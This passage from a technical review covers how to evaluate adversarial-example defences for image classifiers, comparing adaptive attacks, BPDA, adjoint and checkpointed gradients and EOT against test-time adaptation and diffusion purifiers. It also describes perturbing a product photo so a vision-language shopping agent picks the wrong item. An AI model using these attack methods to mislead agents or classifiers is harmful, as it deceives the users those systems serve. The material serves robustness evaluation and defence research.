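Chen and colleagues describe defences of this kind as a game with a referee. The defender starts with a network and a rule Γ for updating it. The attacker knows both, takes a set of test images, perturbs them within the budget, and hands over the perturbed set *U′* without the labels. The defender applies the rule to get an updated network Γ(*U′*), and the referee checks how well that network labels *U′*. The attacker's aim is therefore

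$$\max_{U'}\;L\big(\Gamma(U'),\,U'\big)$$

where *L* is the loss on the correct labels. The difficulty is that *U′* appears twice. Any change to the images also changes the network that will label them, so images that fool the present network may not fool the one that they produce.

But the attacker can run Γ too. In the simplest version, the fixed point attack, the attacker uses PGD against the current network, runs the defence on the resulting images to get an updated network, attacks that one, and repeats. At the end, the attacker keeps the set of images that did most damage to the network it produced. This can fail because each round only targets the network from the round before. Chen and colleagues' stronger method, the Greedy Model Space Attack (GMSA), keeps all the networks from earlier rounds and searches for images that fool them together. One version maximises the average loss:

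$$\frac{1}{i+1}\sum_{j=0}^{i}L\big(F^{(j)},U'\big)$$

Here $F^{(0)}$ to $F^{(i)}$ are the networks collected so far. The method relies on transfer, since a perturbation that fools several versions of a network will often fool the next one.

Against DENT, an attack that ignored the defence worked as well as adaptive attacks. Chen and colleagues tested DENT+ on 1,000 random CIFAR-10 images. The Carmon network alone had 57.3% robust accuracy, and DENT+ had 80.1% when they ran AutoAttack directly on it, much as Wang and colleagues had reported. They then ran PGD on the static network, making 14 searches of 100 steps for each image and keeping the result with the highest probability for a wrong class. DENT+ scored 58.4% on these images, compared with 58.4% under the fixed point attack and 58.5% under GMSA.

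The gain had shrunk from 22.8 points to 1.1. Across seven networks, DENT+ appeared to add between 21 and 27 points under AutoAttack, but under the best of the other attacks its effect ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 2.4. Even these small gains are doubtful, because the static figures come from AutoAttack and the DENT figures from different attacks, and one point represents only ten images.

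A likely explanation is that DENT has no access to the correct label, so lowering the entropy tends to make the network more certain of the class it already predicts, right or wrong. AutoAttack doesn't increase the network's confidence in a mistake once the label has changed, and a slight adjustment to the network may therefore return the image to its correct class. AutoAttack also returns the unaltered image when it fails, as Croce and colleagues point out, so an evaluator who transfers its output is partly testing the defence on clean images. Both problems probably affected Wang and colleagues' offline attack.

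The comparison also shows the attack with more access doing less damage, the opposite of what one would expect. AutoAttack had full access to DENT+ and left it at 80.1%, while an attack that ignored DENT reduced it to 58.4%. A white-box threat model specifies what the attacker may use, but it doesn't guarantee that the attack uses it well.

### Whether moving last helps

Simulation mattered much more for other defences that learn at test time. Chen and colleagues tested runtime masking and cleansing (RMC), which retrains the network for each input on similar images from an enlarged training set and keeps the changes for later inputs. They also tested domain-adversarial training (DANN), which trains a new network for every test set on the labelled training images and the unlabelled test images. A third defence repeats adversarial training from scratch, with fresh random numbers, after the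 defender receives the test images. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for these defences and DENT+.

| Defence | Static model alone | Defence, when PGD targets only the static model | Defence under the fixed point attack | Defence under the better GMSA version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DENT+ | 57.3% | 58.4% | 58.4% | 58.5% |
| RMC | 44.3% | 71.7% | 40.8% | 39.6% |
| DANN | 0.0% | 60.5% | 54.0% | 5.5% |
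| Fresh adversarial training | 45.3% | 59.1% | 58.6% | 54.1% |

RMC looked 27 points better than its static model until the attacker simulated RMC, and then it looked worse than the static model. DANN survived the fixed point attack but not GMSA. In both cases the attacker succeeded with simulated copies, without seeing the defender's random draws or the network that would finally label the images.

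These results suggest that moving last is usually not an advantage in itself. DENT acts last, but its developer has already fixed its rule, so it is a fixed function from a batch of images to a batch of labels. An attacker who has the rule and the batch can work out the response to any perturbation before sending it. Searching this function takes a lot of computation, since ten steps need about 26 times the operations of the static network. The stale gradient makes the search harder but hides no information from the attacker.

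Moving last does help the defender if the response depends on something the attacker can't work out in advance. Fresh adversarial training is the one case in the table where a substantial gain remained. Chen and colleagues trained ten networks in the same way as the defender, attacked them together, and tried the images on another new network. That network scored 54.12%, compared with 45.29% for a static network whose weights the attacker had. *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) calls this a translucent-box attacker, one who knows the training process but not the resulting parameters and has to work with surrogates.

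That gain of almost nine points should be treated with caution. Attacking ten networks together instead of one at a time lowered the score by more than four points, and more surrogates might lower it further. The comparison also gives the attacker the weights of one network and not the other, so a network trained once and kept secret might do just as well at first, although the same secret network would be reused for every test set. Each new set of images also requires a complete training run, which on CIFAR-10 means 110 passes through the training data.

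### One image or the whole batch

Other people's images can also make the defence's response unpredictable. If a cloud service groups 128 uploads into a batch, an attacker who sent only one of them cannot compute DENT's adjustment exactly and has to find a perturbation that works in most of the batches the image might join. An attacker who supplies the whole batch does not face this uncertainty. Mao and colleagues' defence raises the same issue, because its published code draws comparison images from the batch.

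In Wang and colleagues' main tests, the attacker could perturb every image in a batch but could not choose which images went into it. Chen and colleagues also tried an attacker who could choose, by collecting up to 256 images, perturbing them, sorting them by label, and submitting them in that order. Against this attacker, the Carmon network scored 51.8% with DENT+ and 57.3% without it. All seven networks did worse with DENT+, by 2.5 to 7.7 points.

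The sorting probably exploits the term in DENT+ that favours a variety of classes. A batch of 128 from a sorted set of 256 contains only about half of the ten classes, so the term pushes the network to assign some images to classes that are absent. In an ordinary CIFAR-10 test, every class is about equally common, so the term does little harm. A camera that films the same road for an hour would supply much less balanced batches, even without an attacker. An evaluator testing a batch-level defence should therefore report who controls the batch and how the test mixed its classes.

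### Attackers who do not know the defence

Many real attackers know less than a white-box evaluation assumes. Someone who uploads a doctored photograph to a website may not know how the site processes it before classification. *Sitatapatra* (2019) argues for defending against this kind of attacker. It embeds secret keys in neural networks to stop an adversarial image made for one copy of a network from working on copies with other keys, which would block low-effort attacks at scale. It concedes that anyone with access to a protected system can observe its inputs and outputs and build adversarial images for that system, and that giving every cheap mass-market device its own key would be impractical.

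Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, measured how much such protection depends on the attacker not knowing the defence. They studied an AI agent that looks at a simulated shop page with five products and picks the one the user asked for. The agent runs on Qwen3-VL-8B, an openly available model that takes images and text. The attacker alters the photograph of one wrong product so that the agent chooses it. In the grey-box setting, the attacker knows the model and the task but not the defence. An adaptive attacker also knows the defence and optimises the perturbation through it.

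| Defence | Pages | Accuracy, grey-box attacker | Accuracy, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression at quality 60 | 60 | 40.0% (28.3 to 51.7) | 8.3% (1.7 to 16.7) |
| Added random noise | 60 | 39.6% (28.3 to 51.3) | 12.1% (5.0 to 20.0) |
| Diffusion purifier, one fixed noise level | 60 | 85.0% (75.0 to 93.3) | 50.8% (38.3 to 63.3) |
| Diffusion purifier "Divide-and-Conquer" | 60 | 87.5% (79.2 to 94.2) | 57.5% (45.0 to 70.0) |
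| The same purifier with more noise | 60 | 89.2% (81.7 to 95.8) | 80.8% (70.8 to 90.0) |

The brackets give 95% intervals. With JPEG compression, the agent chose correctly on 24 of 60 pages against the grey-box attacker and on 5 against the adaptive one. The two intervals don't overlap, so the choice of pages is unlikely to explain the fall. But the adaptive attacker also searched for longer, taking another 60 steps from the best grey-box perturbation. Those steps may account for some of the fall, since the grey-box perturbations had fooled the undefended agent on only 43 of the 60 pages. Giving the grey-box attacker the same extra steps would separate the effect of the longer search from that of adapting to the defence.

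An earlier study, PRAC, supports the same conclusion. Lin and colleagues report that in PRAC, JPEG compression at quality 75 cut an attack's success rate on Qwen3-VL from 93.3% to 21.6%, and optimising the attack through the compression raised it to 53.3%.

The shop-page figures apply to a narrow setting. The attacker could change each colour value in the photograph by up to 64/255, eight times the usual limit and enough for people to notice, although two annotators could still recognise the products. The pages were simulated, and the adaptive results cover one model. The figures are also upper bounds on accuracy under attack, and those for the diffusion purifiers are probably loose. When Lin and colleagues ran the attack for longer on 20 pages, accuracy with the fixed-noise purifier fell by a further 15 points. When they doubled the budget to 128/255, half the full range of colour values,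 on ten pages, the agent defended by Divide-and-Conquer was still right 30% of the time, though an effective attack with that much freedom should succeed almost everywhere.

Grey-box results also depend on what the attacker guesses. In a separate test with the usual limit of 8/255, the same model answered questions about text in 126 photographs. Lin and colleagues first used a set of perturbations, some of which they had built to survive JPEG qualities from 60 to 95. Compressing the images at quality 20 kept accuracy at 66.9%. When they added a perturbation built for qualities from 10 to 95, accuracy fell to 57.1%. Neither attacker knew the defence, but the second had prepared for a wider range of compression. Anyone who expects a website to compress its images could do the same.

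A limited-knowledge test can show that a defence stops particular attacks prepared without taking it into account. This is useful to an operator who faces mass-produced attacks and can change the defence when its details leak. The test can't show how robust the defence is once an attacker learns about it, and *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* gives little weight to tests in which the attacker is unaware of the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) says that in any convincing threat model, the attacker should at least know the architecture and training algorithm and be able to query the system.

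A limited-knowledge test also does not reliably show which of two defences is better. In the shop-page study, the purifier with one fixed noise level and the stronger version of Divide-and-Conquer were four points apart against the grey-box attacker, well within the uncertainty of a 60-page test. They were 30 points apart against the adaptive attacker.

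## Computing gradients through the defence

An attacker with full access to a defence still needs a gradient, which backpropagation computes quickly for an ordinary network. For a purifier that updates the image 100 or 1,500 times, plain backpropagation can use all the memory of a large graphics processor, so evaluators have tried several substitutes. The measured robust accuracy of a single defence has differed by as much as 67 percentage points between substitutes.

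### Why backpropagation runs out of memory

Let $z_0$ be the input image and $z_K$ the purified image after *K* steps. Each step applies a function *D*, which usually contains a neural network, to the current image and some fresh random numbers $r_k$:

$$z_{k+1}=D(z_k,r_k)$$

Backpropagation through one step needs the activations of every layer inside *D*, which take up far more memory than the image. Because the backward pass runs from the last step to the first, the software normally stores the activations from all *K* steps until the backward pass reaches them, so memory use grows in proportion to *K*.

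Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, could compute gradients through at most 20 steps of a diffusion purifier with 40 gigabytes of memory, but DiffPure uses 100 steps. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* reports a similar limit for a purifier that is built on an energy-based model and uses 1,500 steps. Even with a single image, ordinary backpropagation ran out of memory after 150 steps on a 16-gigabyte processor.

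### Leaving the defence out of the backward pass

BPDA avoids the problem by replacing the defence with something simpler in the backward pass. If *g* is the defence and *f* the classifier, the true gradient is

$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x)),y)=J_g(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_z L(f(z),y)\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

where the matrix $J_g$, the Jacobian, records how each colour value in the output responds to each one in the input. BPDA uses the Jacobian of a differentiable stand-in instead. The usual stand-in is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, so $J_g$ disappears from the formula. The attacker runs the real defence, computes the classifier's gradient at the purified image, and applies that gradient to the original image. This takes no more memory than attacking the classifier alone.

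The identity works well if a change to the input reaches the output more or less intact. JPEG compression roughly meets this condition. It divides the image into small blocks, converts each block to a set of frequency coefficients, and rounds every coefficient to a multiple of some step. Rounding leaves no usable gradient, but when a coefficient changes by several steps, its rounded value changes by about the same amount, as the identity assumes. The 2018 paper that introduced BPDA used the identity against JPEG compression. The approximation gets worse at low quality settings, where many high-frequency coefficients round to zero, which removes part of the perturbation.

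A diffusion purifier also returns an image that looks much like its input, but it first hides small changes under noise and then reconstructs the detail from what it has learnt about natural images. Some changes disappear, while others affect the reconstruction. The attacker needs to know which ones affect it, but a gradient computed with the identity in place of the purifier treats them all alike.

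The error also builds up over many steps. Suppose each step shrinks some part of the perturbation by 3%. The identity approximates one step well, but after 100 steps only $0.97^{100}$, or about 5%, of that part remains. Croce and colleagues also warn that BPDA with the identity can be weaker against procedures with many iterations.

The table compares BPDA with attacks that send gradients through the purifier, all on CIFAR-10 at the usual limit of 8/255.

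| Defence | Evaluation | Robust accuracy under BPDA | With gradients through the purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Lee and Kim | 81.45% | 46.84% |
| DiffPure | Du, Hill and Cai | 86.08% | 41.76% |
| GDMP, a guided diffusion purifier | Lee and Kim | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| ADP, by Yoon and colleagues | Lee and Kim | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| DISCO, which re-estimates each pixel | Lee and Kim | 47.18% | 0.00% |

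Lee and Kim ran BPDA for 100 iterations and PGD for 200, so the gradient was not the only difference in their tests. Du, Hill and Cai used 100 iterations for both and found an even larger gap for DiffPure.

BPDA can also hide the effect of a design choice. GDMP uses guidance, which steers purification towards the input image to preserve its content. Lee and Kim tested GDMP with two kinds of guidance and with none. Under BPDA, all three versions scored between 74% and 76%. When the attack used gradients through a shortened version of the purifier, GDMP scored 38.44% without guidance, 24.06% with one kind and 6.88% with the other, so guidance had made the defence much weaker.

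ADP, unlike some other defences in the table, did not need a stand-in to save memory. It purifies in at most eight steps, so Lee and Kim could backpropagate through all of them. Their results agree closely with those of two other groups. They measured 33.48%, and Croce and colleagues had measured 33.7% for the same defence. With a larger classifier behind the purifier, Lee and Kim measured 37.11%, and *ADBM* later reported 37.65%.

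### Two inner-optimisation defences

BPDA worked much better against two of the defences in the study by Croce and colleagues. One was closed-loop control, which corrects a network's activations with small offsets found by gradient descent. If layer *i* produces activations $a_i$, the next layer receives $a_i+u_i$, where $u_i$ is the offset. An exact attack would have to differentiate through this gradient descent. With BPDA, the attacker can compute the offsets properly in the forward pass and treat them as constants in the backward pass, so the derivative of $a_i+u_i$ with respect to $a_i$ is one.

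Closed-loop control's developers had reported 11% robust accuracy under PGD at 8/255, which already suggested a weak defence. Croce and colleagues therefore tested the strongest claim, 34.5% robust accuracy at the much smaller limit of 2/255. They first lowered this to 9.5%, then to 5.6% with a final attack that combined APGD with BPDA. The network alone scored 0.0%, so the offsets seem to have helped a little, but they made inference 59 times slower.

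The other defence, by Shi and colleagues, purifies the image by reducing a self-supervised loss, which measures performance on a task whose answer comes from the image itself rather than a human label. They assume that an adversarial perturbation disrupts this task as well as the classification, and that repairing the task will also repair the classification. They reported 51.02% at 8/255.

The ordinary form of BPDA takes the classifier's gradient only at the final image, which may have moved some way from the input. Croce and colleagues used the whole trajectory of the purification. An attacker can do this by averaging the classifier's gradient over the intermediate images:

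$$\bar g=\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K}\nabla_z L(f(z),y)\Big|_{z=z_k}$$

The average includes the gradients at the unpurified input, where the identity approximation is exact, and at the image that the classifier will label. Computing it does not require differentiating through the purifier, and the attacker can keep memory use low by processing the intermediate images one at a time.

The trajectory attack reduced robust accuracy to 3.7%. The static model again scored 0.0%, and the defence had made inference 518 times slower. *ADBM* later attacked the same type of defence with 200 steps of PGD and measured 4.56%. Results from two rather different attacks therefore indicate that very little of the reported 51.02% was real.

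BPDA probably succeeds here because both defences add a correction to a signal they otherwise leave unchanged, whereas a diffusion purifier replaces much of the signal. The number of steps therefore doesn't reliably predict whether the identity approximation will work, and an evaluator has to test that approximation against a better gradient where one is available.

### The adjoint method and shortened purifiers

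DiffPure's developers tried to compute the gradient through the whole purification. They used the adjoint method, which treats the many small steps as an approximation to a continuous path. In the simpler case without random noise, the image follows a differential equation, $dx/dt=v(x,t)$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image at time *t*, written $a(t)$, follows another:

$$\frac{da}{dt}=-\Big(\frac{\partial v}{\partial x}\Big)^{\top}a(t)$$

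Starting from the purified image and its gradient, the attacker solves both equations back to the input. This reconstructs the intermediate images on the way, so the attacker does not need to store them or the activations.

This is exact for the continuous equations. A computer can only solve them in finite steps, so the reconstructed images may drift from those the purifier produced. The attacker then evaluates the derivatives at slightly wrong images, and the errors feed into the rest of the calculation. Lee and Kim attribute the method's weakness as an attack to its dependence on the numerical solver.

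They also tested this directly on a version of DiffPure that adds no random noise during denoising and takes only ten denoising steps, few enough for ordinary backpropagation. Under PGD, its robust accuracy was 70.47% with gradients from the adjoint method and 35.96% with gradients from direct backpropagation. Both attacks used the same step size for the purification, so the adjoint method's wrong gradients accounted for about half of the apparent robustness.

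The same problem affected the network with a differential-equation layer that RobustBench admitted to its leaderboard. The network's developers had computed gradients with the adjoint method and reported 57.76% robust accuracy for a smaller version. When Lee and Kim backpropagated through the solver's steps instead, AutoAttack lowered this to 49.28%, below the 53.69% of the classifier without the layer.

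Lee and Kim could not backpropagate directly through the full DiffPure, so they used what they call a surrogate process, which removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. The attacker differentiates through this shorter purifier and tests the resulting perturbation on the full one.

| Gradient used in the attack on DiffPure | Steps differentiated | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
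| Adjoint method | 100 | 74.38% |
| Surrogate | 4 | 62.93% |
| Surrogate | 10 | 50.12% |
| Surrogate | 20 | 46.84% |

Even a crude four-step surrogate was better than the adjoint method. Longer surrogates were stronger in this test, but in another, which added about twice as much noise before purification, adding steps sometimes made the attack less successful. An evaluator should therefore try several surrogates. Lee and Kim did so for their own defence, which purifies each image eight times in succession. Six surrogates gave results from 55.82% to 62.73%, and they reported the lowest. BPDA had given 88.40% against the same defence.

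### Exact gradients by checkpointing

Checkpointing computes the exact gradient by storing less and recalculating more. Engineers had already used it to train deep networks. To attack a purifier, let $g_k$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the intermediate image $z_k$. The chain rule gives each gradient from the one after it:

$$g_k=\Big(\frac{\partial D(z_k,r_k)}{\partial z_k}\Big)^{\top}g_{k+1}$$

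Only one step of the purifier appears in this formula, so the computer needs the activations of only one step at a time. The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Run the purifier forwards without keeping any activations. Save each image $z_k$ and the random numbers $r_k$.
2. Classify the purified image $z_K$ and compute the gradient $g_K$ there.
3. Load the previous image and its random numbers, and run that one step again, this time keeping the activations.
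4. Backpropagate through the step to obtain the previous gradient, then delete the activations.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the gradient reaches the input.

Saving the random numbers is essential because, with new ones, step 3 would produce a different image and the gradient would mix two different runs of the purifier.

Du, Hill and Cai describe the memory use as constant in the number of steps, although the saved images and random numbers do accumulate. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, which take up about 12 kilobytes at the usual precision, so the images and random numbers for 1,500 steps need only about 37 megabytes. They keep this data in main memory. In their tests on the energy-based purifier, the graphics processor's memory use stayed level as they increased the number of steps. The attack took about twice as long as ordinary backpropagation because it computes every step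 again. They also checked that the two methods gave the same gradients to within about one part in a million.

The total computation is still large. *ADBM* attacks DiffPure with 200 PGD iterations and averages each gradient over 20 random runs of 100 steps, so it calls the diffusion network 400,000 times per image. Du, Hill and Cai report that their own attack with exact gradients took 18 minutes per image. In their tests, the adjoint method took 23 minutes and was weaker, and a surrogate took about 4 minutes.

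A defender can reduce this computation by purifying in fewer steps. *ADBM* replaced DiffPure's usual random denoising with DDIM, which can take larger steps and adds no new randomness as it denoises. With DDIM, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 41.21% at 100 denoising steps, 42.16% at five and 41.41% at one. The extra steps did not measurably improve robustness, and they raised accuracy on clean images by less than two percentage points. With five steps, the full attack takes about as much computation as AutoAttack does on an ordinary network.

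Checkpointing solves only the memory problem. It multiplies the same matrices as ordinary backpropagation, so the gradient can still vanish or explode over a long purification. This was one reason Kang and colleagues added an extra term to the loss in DiffAttack.

### How DiffPure's score fell

All the following figures come from white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. DiffPure's developers tested it with two classifiers, WideResNet-28-10 and the larger WideResNet-70-16, and mixing up their results can make one attack look stronger than another.

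| Evaluation | Gradient | Images | Smaller classifier | Larger classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure's developers, 2022 | Adjoint method | 512 | 70.64% | 71.29% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | 20-step surrogate | 512 | 46.84% | 51.13% |
| Kang and colleagues, 2023 | Segment by segment, with an added loss | 512 stated, probably 64 | 46.88% | 45.31% |
| *ADBM*, 2024 | Exact | 512 | 42.4% (five-step version) | 45.83% |
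| Du, Hill and Cai, 2026 | Exact | 510 | 42.75% | not reported |

*ADBM* does not name the classifier beside its figure of 45.83%, but the earlier results it quotes for comparison are for the larger one. The figure therefore improves on Lee and Kim's 51.13% by about five points and is not directly comparable with Du, Hill and Cai's 42.75%.

The largest fall came in 2023, when Lee and Kim changed both the gradient and the search. DiffPure's developers had used the version of AutoAttack meant for random defences, whereas Lee and Kim obtained their lowest figures with 200 steps of PGD. They also tried other combinations, which show how much each change contributed with the smaller classifier:

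| | AutoAttack | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint method | 70.64% | 74.38% |
| Surrogate | 63.60% | 46.84% |

Replacing the adjoint method but keeping AutoAttack lowered the score by only 7 points, and replacing AutoAttack but keeping the adjoint method did not lower it at all. Replacing both lowered it by almost 24 points, so a researcher who had tried only one change might have concluded that the original evaluation was nearly right.

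It is still unclear why AutoAttack performs poorly. *ADBM* also found it weak with exact gradients, measuring 62.70% under AutoAttack and 42.2% under PGD for the five-step DiffPure, and suggests that randomness interferes with the automatic choice of step size. But Du, Hill and Cai obtained 42.75% under APGD, which adjusts its step size in the same way, and 41.76% under PGD, so step size alone can't explain the gap.

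#### DiffAttack's extra loss

Kang and colleagues tried to shorten the path that the gradient has to travel. At each noise level *t*, DiffPure produces one image $x_t$ while adding noise and another, $x'_t$, while removing it. DiffAttack tries to push these apart while also making the classifier wrong:

$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\,\mathbb E_t\big[\alpha(t)\,d(x_t,x'_t)\big]$$

Here *d* measures the distance between the two images, α(*t*) weights the noise levels, and λ sets the importance of the extra term. Because this term applies to intermediate images, its gradient passes through fewer steps than the classifier's gradient. The classifier is also more likely to mislabel an image that the purifier reconstructs badly. The attack worked best when Kang and colleagues applied the extra term at noise levels spread evenly over the whole process.

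Researchers disagree about whether DiffAttack's gradients are exact. Kang and colleagues describe saving the intermediate images and recomputing the purification one segment at a time, applying the chain rule as checkpointing does. Du, Hill and Cai object in an appendix that the code still uses the adjoint method for DiffPure and that the extra loss makes the gradient an approximation. The second objection is weak, because the extra loss changes the attack's objective but the gradient of the new objective can still be computed exactly. The objection about the adjoint method is more serious, but it is inconsistent with their paper's main text, which describes DiffAttack as an implementation of exact backpropagation by checkpointing.

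DiffAttack's 46.88% is a poor reference point whichever description is right, because scores on fresh draws were higher and the number of images Kang and colleagues used is in doubt.

#### Whether the newer estimates agree

*ADBM* tested whether a longer search would strengthen the attack. Doubling the number of random runs behind each gradient changed its result from 45.83% to 45.64%, and doubling the PGD steps changed it to 46.16%. Both differences are well within the variation between repeated runs, so this particular attack seems to have reached its limit.

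The 2026 figure of 42.75% is lower partly because Du, Hill and Cai scored a vote over 50 runs. On a single run, their attack left DiffPure at 45.69% with APGD and 43.53% with PGD. These figures are only one to three points below the 46.84% that Lee and Kim obtained with a surrogate and the same classifier, and a gap that small could easily come from using different samples of about 500 images.

Du, Hill and Cai found a larger advantage for exact gradients when they reran the surrogate attack on their own 510 images. Under the vote, robust accuracy was 50.59% against the surrogate attack and 41.76% against PGD with exact gradients. But accuracy on clean images was lower in the surrogate test, at 87.06% instead of 93.33%, which they attribute to the surrogate's denoising steps. The two attacks may therefore not have faced exactly the same defence. The surrogate attack still found most of the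 weakness in about a quarter of the time, which makes it useful for a first test.

Evaluations with exact gradients give similar results. For single runs, the results from *ADBM* and from Du, Hill and Cai lie between about 42% and 46%, even though they include two classifiers and a shortened DiffPure. *DiffHammer*'s 42.54% falls in the same range. With around 500 images, each figure has a margin of error of about four points, so there is no good evidence that they differ.

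This agreement suggests that the calculations are correct, since separate teams wrote and ran the attacks. It is weaker evidence about DiffPure's true robustness, because the attacks all search in much the same way, following an averaged gradient of the classification loss for 100 or 200 steps, and could all miss the same adversarial examples.

The choice of images can also affect the score. On the 60 images that Du, Hill and Cai used for their repeated trials, DiffPure's average score under the 50-run vote was 15 points above the result for all 510. Choosing 60 images at random would rarely produce a difference this large.

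There is no similar agreement among results on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, where evaluators use a perturbation limit of 4/255. With the same type of classifier, ResNet-50, DiffPure's developers reported 40.93% accuracy under attack and Lee and Kim reported 38.71%. Kang and colleagues later reported 28.13%, and Du, Hill and Cai 22%. Lee and Kim had enough compute for only 20 attack steps on these images. Du, Hill and Cai used 50 steps but tested only 100 images, so their figure has a margin of error of about eight points. The downward trend suggests that stronger attacks could lower accuracy further.

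To attack purifiers protected by a majority vote, *DiffBreak* makes low-frequency changes, which vary smoothly across the image. These changes come from a different set of allowed perturbations, so robust accuracy under this attack is not comparable with the ℓ∞ results at 8/255. A lower number would not show that *DiffBreak* computes better gradients than *ADBM* or MEFA.

### An energy-based defence with a misleading exact gradient

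Exact differentiation can still give a poor attack if the defence responds to its input in jumps. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu's energy-based defence is an example. It uses a network *U* that gives low values, called energies, to natural-looking images. The purifier moves the image towards lower energy 1,500 times, adding a little noise $r_k$ each time:

$$z_{k+1}=z_k-\frac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla U(z_k)+\eta\,r_k$$

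The number η sets the step size. Each step already contains a gradient, so an attacker who differentiates it needs the second derivatives of *U*:

$$\frac{\partial z_{k+1}}{\partial z_k}=I-\frac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla^2U(z_k)$$

The published network uses the leaky ReLU activation function. Its graph is two straight lines that meet at zero, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the corner. The second derivatives of *U* are therefore zero almost everywhere, and each step's Jacobian reduces to the identity *I*. As Du, Hill and Cai point out, BPDA with the identity therefore gives the exact gradient for this defence.

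But the purifier does respond to changes in the image. As a colour value changes, parts of the network cross from one straight line to the other, and the purifier's next move changes abruptly. A gradient describes only the tiny region before the next jump. Rounding in JPEG compression also causes jumps, but there the identity approximates the combined effect of many jumps well. For the purifier, the identity leaves out the entire response to the perturbation.

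Du, Hill and Cai therefore trained a new energy-based model with a smooth version of leaky ReLU, which replaces the corner with a curve. The curve has a nonzero second derivative, so exact gradients can reflect the purifier's response. They tested the model on the same 510 images with the usual limit of 8/255.

| Model | Attack | Runs in the vote | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | BPDA, as reported by its developers | 150 | 54.90% |
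| Published | BPDA, repeated by Du, Hill and Cai | 50 | 53.50% |
| Retrained with smooth activations | BPDA | 50 | 49.80% |
| Retrained with smooth activations | Exact gradients | 50 | 6.08% |

Du, Hill and Cai sometimes compare 6.08% with 54.90%, but these figures come from different models. A fairer comparison uses the two results for the retrained model, where switching from BPDA to exact gradients lowered measured robustness by almost 44 percentage points.

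The published model is probably also much less robust than 54.90%, because it has the same structure as the retrained one and behaves similarly under BPDA and on clean images. However, the 6.08% figure does not measure the published defence's robustness. A direct test would be to make adversarial images on the smooth model and run them through the original, without needing a gradient through the original.

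## Averaging the attack over the defence's randomness

An attacker can counter a stochastic defence with expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over several random draws so that the perturbation works on most of them. This multiplies the computation the attack needs. Researchers disagree about how often attackers need EOT and whether randomness offers any protection when EOT is done properly.

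### The averaged gradient and its error

The attacker wants a perturbation δ that raises the loss on a typical run, so the objective is the expected loss over the defence's random numbers *r*:

$$H(\delta)=\mathbb E_r\big[L(f(x+\delta;r),y)\big]$$

If the loss is smooth enough, the gradient of this average equals the average of the gradients from individual runs. The attacker can't average over every possible draw, but can estimate the result from *m* independent ones:

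$$\hat g_m=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\nabla_\delta L(f(x+\delta;r_j),y)$$

The estimate is right on average. To see how far it strays, take a single colour value and let *s* be the standard deviation of its gradient from run to run. The variances of independent draws add up, and dividing the sum by *m* divides its variance by *m*², so

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g_m)=\frac{m\,s^2}{m^2}=\frac{s^2}{m},\qquad \text{standard error}=\frac{s}{\sqrt m}$$

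Halving the error therefore takes four times as many draws. Twenty draws reduce it by a factor of about 4.5, and 200 draws by a factor of about 14.

PGD uses only the sign of each gradient value, so an error matters when it flips the sign. Suppose the true average for some colour value is a tenth of *s*, and the errors follow a normal distribution. One draw then gives the correct sign 54% of the time, while averaging 20 draws gives it 67% of the time and averaging 200 gives it 92%. According to *Stochastic Security* (2020), evaluators typically used 10 to 30 draws.

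### More draws or more steps

An attacker who can afford a fixed number of gradients may spend them on better estimates or on more steps. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, cite a standard result on optimisation with noisy gradients. After *T* steps, the remaining error is at most of the order of

$$\frac1T+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt T}$$

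where σ measures how much the gradients vary between runs. Averaging *m* draws at each step replaces σ with σ/√*m*. If the attacker can afford *N* gradients in total, *T* equals *N*/*m*, and the bound becomes

$$\frac mN+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt N}$$

The second term does not depend on how the attacker divides the budget, and the first is smallest when *m* is 1, which suggests taking many small steps with one draw each. The image barely moves between small steps, so the errors of neighbouring steps partly average out.

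The result assumes a suitable step size and a smooth, convex objective, which a neural network does not provide. An attacker who takes large steps with very noisy gradients moves around inside the budget without converging. Draws also have a practical advantage over steps, because a graphics processor can compute several draws at once, while each step has to wait for the previous one.

### The cost for a diffusion purifier

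Take an attack of 100 steps, with 20 draws at each step, on a purifier that takes 100 denoising steps per run:

$$100\times20\times100=200{,}000$$

The attacker has to run 200,000 denoising steps forwards and backwards for one image. Checkpointing adds another 200,000 forward steps. The same attack on a static classifier takes 100 forward and 100 backward passes. Scoring the finished image on 50 validation draws takes only 5,000 more forward steps. The attack needs about 102 million denoising steps in each direction for 512 images, and 2 billion for the full CIFAR-10 test set.

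Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) report in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* that attacking 1,024 larger images (224 by 224 pixels) with 200 steps and 20 draws took about seven days on eight graphics processors. That is about 79 minutes of processor time per image.

For most of their CIFAR-10 results they therefore used 20 steps with ten draws, which requires one-twentieth as many gradients as the full attack. This reduced attack overstated robustness by six or seven points. DiffPure had 55.96% robust accuracy under the reduced attack and 48.93% under the full one, and a version with a smaller diffusion network had 47.27% and 41.02%.

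More draws eventually stop helping the attack. Liu and colleagues plotted accuracy against the number of draws and found that the improvement slowed as the number rose, as the square-root rule predicts. *ADBM*'s attack gained nothing measurable beyond 20 draws.

### The purifier that lost half its robustness

Yoon and colleagues' purifier, ADP, shows how hard it can be to say which part of a better attack did the work. ADP adds random noise ξ to the image, then moves it several times in the direction *s* that a trained network estimates will make it look more natural:

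$$x_0=x+\xi,\qquad x_i=x_{i-1}+\alpha_{i-1}\,s(x_{i-1})$$

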